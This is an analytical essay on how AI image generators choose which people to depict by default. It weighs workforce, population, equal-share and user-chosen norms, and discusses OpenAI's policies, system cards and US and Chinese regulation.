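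The gap between the two kinds of profile may matter more to applicants than the drop. With ordinary photographs, the eight profiles' interview rate was 5.1 points higher than the twelve real candidates' rate, and with generated faces it was 12.3 points higher. An employer with ten interview slots will fill them even if every applicant looks a little worse, but real applicants could lose places to rivals who use generated headshots.

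People may have compared the candidates with the attractive faces they had just seen. Alvero and colleagues cite experiments from the 1980s in which people found others less attractive after looking at very attractive people. But the generated faces also looked more polished and regular than the real ones and had a different demographic mix, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

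The retouched photographs had no effect, but they were a weak comparison. The team smoothed and brightened the skin, imitating a one-tap filter in the photo-editing app Facetune, but didn't change the shape of the face. One of the team's scoring programs rated the retouched photographs only 0.127 points higher on a five-point scale, while human raters had scored the generated faces almost three points above the ordinary photographs on a seven-point scale. Heavier editing might have had an effect. Photographs of equally attractive real people might have had one too, but the experiment didn't include them, so it can't show that the effect is specific to generated faces.

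The statistical evidence is strongest for trustworthiness. The team decided in advance to use one-sided tests, which can detect only lower ratings, and to correct for testing three outcomes. The resulting P values were 0.011 for trustworthiness and 0.037 for both hireability and interviews, all below the usual threshold of 0.05. With two-sided tests and the same correction, they would be about 0.02 for trustworthiness and 0.07 for the other two. Planning a one-sided test is legitimate, but results this close to the threshold need replication.

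The team also chose faces that raters had found especially attractive, with an average of 5.75 out of 7. Faces from the highest-rated generator in its audit averaged only about 5.2, so ordinary generated faces would probably have a smaller effect. The experiment covered one job in one session, with participants who had no stake in whom they chose.

### Do varied pictures provoke resistance?

AlDahoul and colleagues' varied sets lowered people's estimates on all four questions, so they didn't backfire on average. Human-made pictures can apparently have a similar effect. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) reports three preregistered American experiments with about 200 people in each condition. Two compared racially varied sets of media images, such as *Vogue* covers, with mostly white ones, and the third compared film posters of actresses in revealing and non-revealing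 clothes.

Advice from an AI can also affect how people judge one another. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants described strangers' characters from their faces while a simulated AI suggested traits. Some suggestions fitted gender stereotypes and others challenged them, and the researchers report that the suggestions could both amplify and reverse participants' bias.

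People may still prefer pictures that fit the stereotype. In another of Kay and colleagues' experiments, participants chose a picture of an occupation for a business presentation. They were more likely to pick someone of the majority gender in that occupation, even after the researchers controlled for how professional or competent the person looked. Participants also rated a set of search results more highly when its gender balance leaned the same way as the workforce's. They showed no general preference for pictures of men or women.

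A user with four generated pictures of a firefighter might therefore pick the man each time, and other people would see only the man. Varied defaults could then change the pictures a generator produces more than the pictures that circulate. Kay and colleagues suggested that these preferences might change if people came to see the jobs as more balanced, but they didn't test this.

Resistance could also depend on whether viewers know that someone has adjusted the mix of people in the images. Kay and colleagues showed each participant only one set of results per occupation so that nobody would notice the manipulation. AlDahoul and colleagues told participants that an AI or an artist had made the pictures, but an AI label doesn't reveal that researchers retrained the model to vary race and gender. The people who complained about Gemini in 2024 knew, or believed, that Google had intervened. To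 test whether this knowledge matters, an experiment would need to show all participants the same varied pictures and tell only some participants about the correction.

### Years of ordinary exposure

Most of these experiments measured people's answers within minutes. What happens over years depends on how quickly each effect fades. If each set of pictures replaced 7% of a person's estimate, as in Kay and colleagues' experiment, and nothing faded, ten sets with the same skew would replace about half of the original estimate. If each effect disappeared within a day, ten sets spread over a month would have almost no lasting effect. The experiments can't show how quickly the effects fade.

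Kay and colleagues thought the effect could plausibly build up over time, based on cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to television gradually shapes what viewers believe about the world. Glickman and Sharot observed a build-up within a single session of their task with happy and sad faces. Participants judged 50.7% of the groups as sad in the first block of trials with the biased AI, and 61.4% in the sixth. But they saw the AI's answer after each of 300 judgements, which is more concentrated exposure than people get while scrolling. Glickman and Sharot say they don't know how long the bias lasts.

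Outside a laboratory, generated pictures also replace other pictures. If a company replaces a stock photograph of a male executive with a generated one, its customers' beliefs may hardly change. Glickman and Sharot compared generated pictures of managers with pictures of fractals, and AlDahoul and colleagues' baseline group saw no pictures. Those comparisons show the effect of seeing generated pictures, but not how much better or worse they are than the photographs people would otherwise have seen.

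The experiments described so far concern how people judge others, but OpenAI warned that idealised images from DALL-E 3 could make viewers dissatisfied with their own bodies. Research on social media makes that plausible. One study cited by Alvero and colleagues found that Instagram led college women to compare their appearance with others' more than Facebook did, and lowered their satisfaction with their bodies. People might compare themselves less with someone who doesn't exist, although labelling images as AI-generated made no difference to the beliefs AlDahoul and colleagues measured.

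Children might be more susceptible, since they have had less time to learn who does which job. Glickman and Sharot are particularly concerned about this, and Delecourt suggests in a University of California article by Walsh that pictures of doctors could give children biased ideas about who becomes one. Their own experiments tested adults, so these remarks about children are conjectures. The influence could also be helpful. AlDahoul and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that seeing women in science and engineering can motivate girls to enter those fields.

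## Which norm should a default follow?

Developers who change a generator's default must choose which mix of people it should produce. The mix could match the people who do a job, the world's population or the user's surroundings. It could also give every group an equal share, follow whatever the model has learned, or be left to the user. No single norm suits every prompt, because people want pictures for different purposes. A news report about hospital staffing and a leaflet to recruit nurses may need different mixes of nurses.

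### One prompt, two countries

Suppose a user in the United States and a user in Japan each request 100 images of "a nurse". Women make up 87% of registered nurses in the United States. In Japan, they made up about 91% of nurses in 2022, according to the health ministry. Almost all nurses in Japan are Japanese. For equal shares, the table uses five groups based on US census categories: white, Hispanic, Black, Asian and other.

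| Norm | American user | Japanese user | Whom it misrepresents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who do the job | 87 women, 13 men | 91 women, 9 men | Nobody by the count, though men stay rare |
| World population | About 50 women; about 60 people of Asian descent | The same | Women, who do most of the nursing, and most local nurses |
| Equal shares | 50 women; 20 people from each group | The same | Women in both countries, and Japanese nurses |
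| User's location | 87 women if the target is local nurses, about 51 if it is local people | 91 or about 51 | Women, if the target is local people |
| Learned distribution | 58 to 65 women in one audit of Stable Diffusion, 100 in another | The same for the same prompt | Women or men, depending on the model |
| User's choice | Whatever the user selects | Whatever the user selects | Anyone the user leaves out |

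For gender, the choice of norm matters much more than the choice of country. Matching the Japanese workforce instead of the American one changes the gender of four in 100 depicted nurses. Using an even split instead of either workforce changes about 40.

For ethnicity, the country matters a great deal. Equal shares would give the Japanese user 80 nurses from groups that are rare in Japan's hospitals. Matching the world population would do little better, because fewer than 2% of people live in Japan and most people in Asia don't look Japanese.

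### Matching the people who do the job

If developers use workforce figures as the target, anyone can check the results, and developers don't have to decide how society ought to look. Pew Research Center (2018) used this standard when it compared Google image results with the gender make-up of the US workforce. Kay and colleagues call it the "reality model" in their study of image search. In the results they collected in 2013, women would have made up about 45% of the people pictured for a job with equal numbers of women and men. Matching reality would have required only a small change, and they expected users to rate the results about as highly as before.

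Developers can apply the same norm to prompts that mention no job, because a name or a place also carries demographic information. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) tested prompts such as "a person with the last name Charles" against US census figures. It measured the mismatch with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |share in the images − share in the census|

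Flux Schnell, an open-weight generator, matched the census most closely, with an average distance of 0.310, followed by Google's Imagen-4 Fast at 0.312. At that distance, about 31 of every 100 people shown would have to belong to a different racial group for the images to match the census. Imagen-4 Fast showed too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%.

This norm fails when nobody has counted the people in question. For example, there are no statistics on who is "a happy person". Where figures exist, they can conflict. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) cites the United Nations, Eurostat, the International Labour Organization and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which count different populations. A developer who promises to match reality therefore has to specify which population the images should match.

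Critics also object that workforce figures preserve the effects of past exclusion. If employers kept women out of a profession for decades, a generator that matches today's workforce will keep showing mostly men. A defender can reply that the target changes as the workforce does. The images would then avoid exaggerating the imbalance without helping to reduce it.

### The world's population or equal shares

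In 2022, OpenAI said it wanted DALL-E 2 to "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The best argument for this norm is that people everywhere use these systems, so no single country's job market should determine what everyone sees. Raghavan gave a similar reason for the range of people in Gemini's images. This argument supports showing a variety of people, but not necessarily in the same proportions as the world's population.

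World population works best as the norm for a prompt such as "a person", which names no role or place. It works badly for "a nurse" because it doesn't take the role into account. Matching the world's nurses, most of whom are women, would be better and still international, but that is the workforce norm applied worldwide.

Supporters of equal shares instead want viewers to see that anyone could do the job, whoever does it now. Kay and colleagues, who call this approach the "balanced model", expected users to rate such results lower, at least at first. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) presents search algorithms with this aim. About 45% of the images they returned went against the gender stereotype for the job, compared with roughly 30% of Google's.

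Women nurses could fairly object that an even split gives men half the credit for work that women mostly do. A defender of the even split can answer that a recruitment leaflet doesn't record who did the work. That answer is convincing for a leaflet but not for an article about the history of nursing.

Equal numbers also don't guarantee equal treatment. Showing as many male nurses as female ones would do little for men in nursing if most of the men looked ridiculous. Kay and colleagues found that search results portrayed the less common gender in a job as less professional. They describe a "sexy construction worker problem", in which women appear in a male-dominated job but not as credible workers.

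Developers who aim for equal numbers may not get them. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) tested EntiGen, a method that adds demographic descriptions to prompts. The target was for a third of the people in its images to have dark skin, but between 77% and 93% did, depending on the status of the job. Nizam and Davis explain that captions often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so adding "dark skin" to a prompt has a strong effect and adding "light skin" has little.

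### The user's place and purpose

By 2025, OpenAI had moved away from a single worldwide target. It wrote that its data "doesn't suggest there's a single 'correct' or ideal balance" of characteristics such as gender or race, and that it wanted results to eventually suit the user's location. Baum and Villasenor support a similar approach for some prompts. They argue that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show each city's typical mix of people, but that pictures of "a successful person" should vary in ethnicity, gender, age and type of career. Their distinction makes sense because a street scene depicts a particular population, while a successful person could come from any group.

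A user's location is a poor guide to what the picture is for, though. A teacher in Tokyo may be preparing a lesson about hospitals in Kenya, and an American company may be advertising in Japan. Developers could use the rest of the conversation to work out the purpose, but a short prompt often gives no clue.

Local defaults could also repeat local discrimination. If a country's laws or customs keep women from becoming judges, a default that matches the local workforce would show almost no women judges. OpenAI's wording leaves room to avoid this, because it covers "a relevant range of possibilities" and not only the most common kind of person. But a generator that adds women judges no longer matches the local workforce, so OpenAI would need another norm to decide how many to add.

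### Leaving the learned distribution alone

One argument against deliberate correction is that any such change lets a developer's social views into a tool that millions of people use. On this view, the mix a model learns from its training pictures is preferable because nobody planned it. Kay and colleagues also give a practical argument, without endorsing it, that leaving the stereotype in place may please users, who tend to prefer results that fit it.

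Some evidence suggests that models mirror their training data. *GRADE* (2024) compared images generated by several models with the models' training images. The two sets of distributions correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 when the prompts were captions from the training data, and at 0.61 to 0.72 when the prompts were new and left details open.

But the training pictures show what people photograph and put online, not who works as a nurse. Developers have also shaped the results through filters, guidance settings and preference tuning, so there is no untouched distribution to preserve. Nobody chose the share of women among Stable Diffusion's nurses, and neither audit's figure matches the actual share in the United States or Japan.

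A more modest version of this view avoids the objection. Developers could remove distortions that their own filters and tuning introduced, as OpenAI did when it reweighted DALL-E 2's training data. They would be responsible for their own errors without trying to correct society's.

### Letting the user decide

Nizam and Davis built a system that makes users choose the target themselves. It works in four steps:

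1. The user chooses equal shares, national statistics, world statistics or a custom mix.
2. If the choice requires statistics, GPT-4o looks for them and returns the shares, its sources and a confidence score. In one example for doctors, it returned 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82.
3. If the confidence is too low, the system uses equal shares of six skin tones, unless the user has set another fallback.
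4. The system writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the images among them.

They don't claim that any target is correct. The advantage is that the choice is visible, so others can dispute it and check whether the images match it. When the target was equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, the images' deviation from it fell by an average of 69% to 91%, depending on the model.

Most people who want a quick picture of a nurse won't choose a target, so the system still needs a default. Nizam and Davis fall back on equal shares, but whether that is the right norm is the question the user was supposed to answer. They also acknowledge that someone could use the system to deliberately exclude a group.

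*Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an "agonistic" interface that lets users choose between interpretations of a prompt instead of setting percentages. It searches Wikipedia for disputed topics related to the prompt and offers several interpretations, each with a reason. The user picks one before seeing any finished images. The name comes from agonistic pluralism, the political theory that democracies should give conflict a productive outlet instead of trying to eliminate it.

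Twenty-nine students made collages with this agonistic interface and three others, one of which rewrote prompts using DALL-E's leaked diversity instructions. They described 21% of the images they added with the agonistic interface as expanding what they had originally intended, compared with 7% with the diversity rewriting. They also cited diversity as a reason for choosing an image much more often when they had seen the competing readings than when the software had added variety for them.

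Many participants found the automatic diversity fake. One said the people in pictures of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked like modern people placed in the wrong period. Others welcomed the diversity where it matched their experience, as in images of a varied crowd of Christian worshippers.

The study also shows a weakness of leaving the decision to users. One participant saw a picture of a Sudanese Arab, said the collage had no one with that identity, and later rejected the picture because it felt unfamiliar. Users who choose for themselves may keep choosing what they already know. All the participants attended the same American university, so people elsewhere might respond differently.

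### Is a picture a claim about the world?

Some of the disagreement depends on whether a picture is a general statement or only an example. A picture of a woman nurse is false if it means that nurses are women, but as an example it is no more false than a picture of a tall nurse.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech to separate these questions for AI-generated text. Austin distinguished a sentence's words, its purpose and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question, its purpose is to make a request, and its effect may be that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues argue that representational harm is the effect an output has when it further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy.

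Their framework covers only language, and they say it would need some adaptation for pictures. Applied to the picture of the nurse, it suggests that both sides are partly right. The picture is meant as an example and contains nothing equivalent to "all" or "most". But a long series of such examples can still lead people to believe that nurses are women, as the experiments on viewers suggest.

The words around a picture can make it a claim about a whole group. Captioning a picture "a typical nurse" in a textbook makes a claim about nurses in general, and so does generating a set of pictures when someone asks a chatbot what Japanese nurses look like. The workforce norm fits these cases best because the pictures are meant to inform. A user who wants a character for a children's story hasn't asked who does the job, so accuracy is much less useful to the developer in choosing a default.

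### Can one image be fair?

If 13% of the American workers in an occupation are men, an image generator that gives each portrait of such a worker a 13% chance of showing a man would match that workforce over many users, though a single portrait can't reflect the proportion.

The details of the process matter. Nizam and Davis's system multiplies each group's share by the number of images requested and rounds to the nearest whole number:

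images for a group ≈ group's share × total images

Rounding makes little difference to the batches of 50 that they tested, but it would badly distort small requests:

| Request | American target (13% men) | Japanese target (9% men) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 users, one image each | 0 men | 0 men |
| 25 users, four images each | 25 men | 0 men |

In four images, matching the American workforce would require 0.52 men, which rounds up to one, and matching the Japanese workforce would require 0.36, which rounds down to none. Rounding therefore turns a difference of four percentage points between the workforces into a difference of 25 men per 100 images.

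A random draw avoids this problem, but developers shouldn't rely on a language model to make it. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that these models sample poorly from specified distributions. In one test, a model had to write an image prompt for a person, choosing the person's gender and race according to US census shares. Ordinary software can instead draw the attributes at random and pass them to the model.

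Showing several pictures at once lets users see more of the range. At the American workforce's rate, 43% of random sets of four nurses would include at least one man (1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43). At the Japanese rate, 31% would. If a developer guaranteed a man in every set, at least 25% of the nurses shown would be men, nearly twice the American share and almost three times the Japanese one.

Another option is to leave the feature ambiguous. When Kay and colleagues asked people to label the gender of firefighters in Google's image results, a majority of labellers agreed on only 64% of the images, largely because many showed dark silhouettes in uniform. A silhouette wouldn't work as a portrait, but it could illustrate a fire safety poster without showing the firefighter as a man or a woman.

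### Accurate pictures of an unequal world

In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) argue that a negative association with a group isn't always wrong. Their example is a system that depicts less educated people as less creditworthy. If that is true of the current economy, the information could help governments widen access to credit. Hiding it could lead lenders to approve loans for people without the support they need to repay them.

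*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of software that labels photographs, shows why accuracy isn't a complete defence. Such software may tag men with their professions and women with their looks. Even if every tag is correct, the pattern suggests that work matters more for men and appearance more for women. Similarly, every picture in a set of nurses can be accurate while the selection reinforces a stereotype.

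Removing the pattern can also do harm. Katzman and colleagues warn that giving every group the same distribution of tags can deny how much group membership affects people's lives, which they consider a form of erasure. Images in which half the nurses are men may weaken a stereotype, but they also hide the fact that most nurses are women, which matters to anyone writing about nurses' pay.

Crime and poverty are the hardest cases. For prompts such as "a person with a criminal record", Nizam and Davis set equal shares of skin tones as the target. They reject arrest statistics because these reflect systemic factors such as how the police operate.

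But their reason would also rule out matching workforce figures, which Nizam and Davis allow, because those figures also reflect institutions, including employers who discriminate. Official records could in principle measure well who has a criminal record, so it isn't enough to reply that arrests are a poor measure of who commits crimes while a count of nurses measures exactly who nurses. A better justification is moral. Linking a group to crime degrades its members in a way that linking women to nursing usually doesn't, so the case for accuracy has to be much stronger.

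Bianchi and colleagues object to the request itself, arguing that a generator can't picture "the face of a poor person" without making dangerous assumptions, because poor people don't share a particular look. But a charity or a newspaper may still need the picture. Varying the people shown is probably the least harmful default, since the prompt gives no reason to choose anyone in particular.

### Leaving people out and putting them in

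Katzman and colleagues describe four kinds of representational harm:

- **Reifying** treats social groups as natural and fixed, for example by assuming that software can read gender from a face.
- **Stereotyping** applies an overgeneralised belief to a group, for example by labelling women doctors as nurses.
- **Demeaning** suggests that a group deserves less respect.
- **Erasing** fails to recognise a group or its experiences.

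They argue that these harms damage the standing of whole groups rather than particular individuals. If a generator shows no male nurses, all men in nursing lose recognition, including those who never see the pictures.

Chien and Danks also criticise definitions of harm that count only visible behaviour, such as insults or discrimination, and want to include changes in beliefs and feelings. One of their examples is a narrower range of options. Male nurses face questions about their competence and masculinity, and a man who never considers nursing as a career may have lost something even if nobody has mistreated him. Chien and Danks suggest measuring such losses with existing psychological questionnaires, including one on decision regret.

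It would be hard to trace one man's choice of career to pictures of nurses. Chien and Danks themselves complain that researchers often associate a system's outputs with a social problem without showing that one causes the other. They explain how omission could harm someone, but they don't show how often image generators cause such harm.

People can also have a complaint even when nobody is measurably worse off. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark argue in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (2024) that scholars often confuse harms with wrongs. In philosophy, a harm usually makes someone worse off, while a wrong fails to give someone what they are owed. A generator that never shows Black doctors might wrong them by denying them recognition, even if no viewer's beliefs change.

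Adding people to a picture can also be wrong. When a generator puts Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms, Black people have reason to complain, and so do the regime's victims, because the picture makes a racist army look tolerant. A participant in Shaw and colleagues' study similarly warned that varied pictures of Second World War soldiers could encourage "colorblind racism".

Shaw and colleagues doubt that developers can clearly separate prompts that should produce varied depictions from prompts that shouldn't. They point to *Hamilton*, a popular musical in which actors of colour play the American founders. But the audience at *Hamilton* knows that the casting is deliberate, while someone who gets an unlabelled generated picture may not know that any inaccuracy in it is deliberate. The musical shows that people can enjoy inaccurate casting, but that isn't a reason for developers to make inaccuracy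 the default.

Their better example is the campaign for women's right to vote. One participant hesitated to include women who weren't white, because many of the movement's American leaders held racist views. The participant then learned from the agonistic interface that Black women had led their own suffrage organisations, and changed their mind. Here the more varied picture was also more accurate.

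### Whose categories?

Every numerical target needs a list of groups, and the list usually comes from a particular country. The census-based test in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* uses these shares for the United States:

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| White (non-Hispanic) | 57.46% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 20.02% |
| Black (non-Hispanic) | 12.63% |
| Asian (non-Hispanic) | 6.49% |
| Others | 3.40% |

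Almost every nurse in Japan would fall into the "Asian" row, so the list couldn't show whether a generator leaves out Japan's minorities, such as the Ainu or people of Korean descent. An accurate set of images of Japanese nurses would also be scored as having no racial variety.

Skin tone avoids some of these problems because it is visible in a picture. Nizam and Davis measure it for that reason, although they use racial labels in their prompts when official statistics do. A generator could therefore match a racial target and still miss a skin-tone target.

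Developers can't solve the problem by abandoning categories. Katzman and colleagues point out that removing group labels avoids treating the groups as fixed, but it can also make the groups invisible. Without categories, an auditor can't tell which groups are missing. The best compromise is probably to use local categories to check large sets of images, without telling users that a generated person belongs to any of them.

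### Beauty and age

Nobody proposes a quota of unattractive faces. Someone would have to sort people into attractive and unattractive, and few users would want a menu option for an unattractive nurse. The same norms still apply to beauty and age, with different results.

Age is the easier of the two, because workforce statistics often record it. A set of images of nurses could range from recent graduates to people near retirement, in roughly the proportions found in the workforce. Matching the world's population instead would make about a quarter of the nurses children under 15. A developer who leaves out children because children don't work as nurses is relying on facts about the job, and so needs a reason to ignore similar facts about gender.

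No official body records how attractive nurses are, but a developer could compare generated faces with ordinary photographs. The developer would aim for a similar range of faces overall, including some with wrinkles, scars and crooked teeth, without setting a target for any one face. The result would depend on the choice of photographs, as it did in Alvero and colleagues' audit.

For beauty, equal treatment makes much more sense as a norm than equal shares. Katzman and colleagues argue that software demeans a group if it tags its members "beautiful" less often than other people. By the same reasoning, a generator shouldn't flatter white faces more than Black ones, or make women look younger than men in a job where their real ages are similar. Developers can test for these differences without deciding how attractive anyone should be. But a generator could pass such a test by making everyone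 equally flawless, so it would also need to match the spread of ordinary faces.

The best defence of the current default is that users like it. People tend to prefer attractive faces, and a company that makes its pictures plainer may lose customers. But a plainer default would take little away from users who want glamorous faces, because they can get them by adding a word or two to the prompt.

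## Who sets the defaults now, and who else could?

Developers set the defaults of commercial image generators by choosing the training data, the tuning and the hidden instructions, and they decide how much of this to publish. Governments, the communities depicted, users and outside auditors can all influence the result, but none of them has as much control over what an ordinary user sees. They also differ in how strong their right to decide is, how much they know, and whether they could carry out a decision.

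### OpenAI on its own role

When OpenAI published its demographic figures for GPT-4o in March 2025, it didn't name a target because it didn't think its data pointed to one correct balance. It added that its choices might not match the population of any particular culture or region. But one of its goals for gender was to raise entropy, which moves a model's output towards equal shares whether or not its developers think equal shares are correct. OpenAI expected its results to fall somewhere between showing only one gender and an even split, but didn't specify where.

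Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, described the company's role more modestly in the same week. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), she explained why OpenAI had loosened its rules on image requests, and wrote that employees of AI labs "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. The earlier model had refused to make a person in a picture heavier or make their eyes look more Asian. Jang thought those refusals wrongly implied that such features were offensive.

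Jang's essay is about which requests a company should permit, but defaults raise a different problem. A company can stop refusing requests and leave the choice to the user, but a user who types only "a doctor" hasn't chosen what the doctor looks like. The model still has to draw somebody, whether or not anyone has corrected it. Jang's argument does support making defaults easy to change, because looser rules help a user who gets a thin young doctor and wants a heavier one.

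The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that OpenAI had other motives. Its competitor xAI placed almost no restrictions on images from Grok 3, and AI companies were under political pressure to be "less woke". Principle and competition were both reasons for the policy change, so we can't tell from the change which mattered more.

### Where a doctor's gender would fit in the rulebook

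OpenAI's general rulebook is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions by their authority:

| Level | Who writes the instruction | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, partly in messages that users don't normally see | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | Companies that build on OpenAI's models | OpenAI |
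| User | The person using the product | OpenAI and those companies |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Anyone, even by implication |

OpenAI also sets some defaults at the developer and user levels, but it prefers to make as many defaults as possible into guidelines, which context alone can override. In its example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A preference for depicting a variety of doctors would fit well as a guideline. A request for a surgeon in a London hospital in 1850 would then override it.

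Making varied depictions a guideline also fits OpenAI's hope of matching pictures to a user's location. In ChatGPT, personalisation and localisation may override guidelines but not higher-level rules, except where local law requires it. If OpenAI made varied depictions of doctors a system rule, it couldn't let a user's location change the mix without contradicting its own policy.

In 2023, users extracted diversity rules from ChatGPT's system prompt. Under the 2025 ranking, system prompt instructions take priority over the user's. If such an instruction required the model to vary everyone's descent and made no exceptions, a model that followed the ranking strictly would add other nationalities when a user asked for five Japanese nurses. OpenAI's image policy puts explicit requests first, so a hidden diversity instruction has to include an exception for them.

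OpenAI writes defaults down because it thinks that leaving a model to work them out from broader principles, though possible in theory, would be impractical and make its behaviour less predictable. The same reasoning supports a written default for people's appearance, which would also give critics something to compare the pictures with.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". An underspecified prompt is such a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI added guidance on using conversations and memories as evidence of what people want, and a default of following relevant social norms.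 Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* had said that the ranking of instructions also covers underspecified requests, especially for AI agents that must fill in details while they work.

None of these principles determines the doctor's gender. A user's earlier messages may help if they mention a hospital or a country, but many requests include no such clue. Social norms are also a poor guide to appearance, because many critics want image generators to stop repeating the expectation that a surgeon is a man.

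*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI says the model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, and help the user reflect. If someone asks for a picture of a doctor, ChatGPT could mention that the prompt left the doctor's gender open and offer to draw others. This would respect the user more than silently rewriting the prompt, but would become tiresome with every picture.

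Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A request for a picture of a doctor is a difficult case, since the user may want an accurate picture, a varied set or just any doctor.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. In OpenAI's tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. Those scores are for language models, so they are little evidence of how image generators depict people.

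### Fewer figures than in 2025

OpenAI's March 2025 system card included tables of gender, race and skin tone. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, has no section on demographic representation. Neither does the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September. OpenAI does not explain the omission in either document.

Both cards focus on single images that break OpenAI's rules. For version 2.5, OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images and reported the results in nine categories, such as hate, violence and self-harm. A test like this can't detect a skewed default. A generator could answer 1,000 requests for a doctor with 1,000 pictures of white men and pass in every category, because each picture is harmless by itself.

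Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to demographic testing. OpenAI generated just over 10,000 images to test version 2.0's safeguards. A demographic test with 100 prompts would need only 2,000, at the 20 images per prompt OpenAI used in 2025. Publishing the results may draw political criticism, since some readers would object to a large majority of men and others to an even split that looked engineered. But without published figures, outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI made the corrections it promised in 2025, or whether they worked.

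Other developers reveal different parts of the process. Google explained in 2024 why it wanted Gemini to show a range of people, but not how it had tuned the model. Grok has few restrictions on content, but its defaults are no easier to inspect because xAI removed developers' access to its rewritten prompts. The German company Black Forest Labs has released the weights of several of its FLUX models, so researchers can run them under controlled conditions and count the kinds of people they draw. The weights don't include the training pictures, though, so researchers can learn more about what a model draws than about the reasons for it.

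Developers can argue that somebody has to choose a default, that they know the technology best, and that dissatisfied customers can leave. OpenAI applies the last argument to companies that build on its models. It gives them broad freedom because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to do poorly in an open market.

Competition works much better against refusals than against skewed defaults, because users notice a refusal at once but can't see a skew in a single picture. Customers can punish a company for a visible mistake, such as Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and never notice that most of the faces it generates are young and white. For competition to correct a skewed default, someone has to count who appears across many images and publish the results.

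### A government as a customer

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It gives the example of an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its images. The order doesn't name the model, but the description fits Gemini's errors of February 2024. The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of diversity, equity and inclusion, which it treats as an ideology that threatens reliable AI.

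The order binds federal agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. Agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model must be truthful when users seek facts or analysis, and must give priority to historical accuracy.
- **Ideological neutrality:** developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the model's outputs, unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them.

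The order doesn't regulate the images ChatGPT or Gemini makes for the general public, and its opening section says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

The order also defines a large language model as a generative model that gives natural-language responses to prompts. A chat assistant that draws pictures fits this definition. A model that only turns text into pictures, such as Stable Diffusion, doesn't seem to, although the order's example is about pictures.

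In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies buy technology, issued memorandum M-26-04. The office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts for language models and to obtain documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and model or system cards. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order also requires the guidance to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing, for instance, a system prompt, a specification or evaluations.

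A government buyer can check pictures of the Founding Fathers for accuracy with a test like OpenAI's, because historians know who these men were. But the buyer can't use historical accuracy to choose a default for "a doctor", because a picture of a woman is as accurate as a picture of a man.

The neutrality principle could apply to a developer who deliberately adds women to pictures of doctors, but probably not to one whose model draws mostly men because of its training data, since nobody intended that result. A supporter of the order could argue that deliberate changes deserve more scrutiny because a few people at one company chose them. That is reasonable, but a company that measures a large skew and decides to keep it has also made a choice.

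An elected government has a better claim than a company to represent the public, at least in its own country. But it also has more power to punish, and one administration may forbid what the next requires. Restricting the order to federal purchasing reduces this danger, because a buyer may reasonably specify what it wants. But if a company finds it cheaper to maintain one model for everyone, a rule for federal agencies could still change the pictures the public sees. Nobody can check whether this has happened without demographic counts from before and after the order.

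China directly regulates generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland. Its interim rules, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective measures against discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and several other characteristics when they choose training data, design the model and provide the service. The wording is broad enough to cover a generator that never shows members of ethnic minorities in respected jobs, but it doesn't specify what mix of people the generator should show instead.

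### Asking the people in the pictures

OpenAI lets public figures opt out of appearing in its images. Jang explained that the company preferred an opt-out list to deciding for itself who was important enough to protect. Communities have no equivalent, because a generated picture of "a Bangladeshi woman" shows no real person who could opt out, even though it may affect how viewers see Bangladeshi women.

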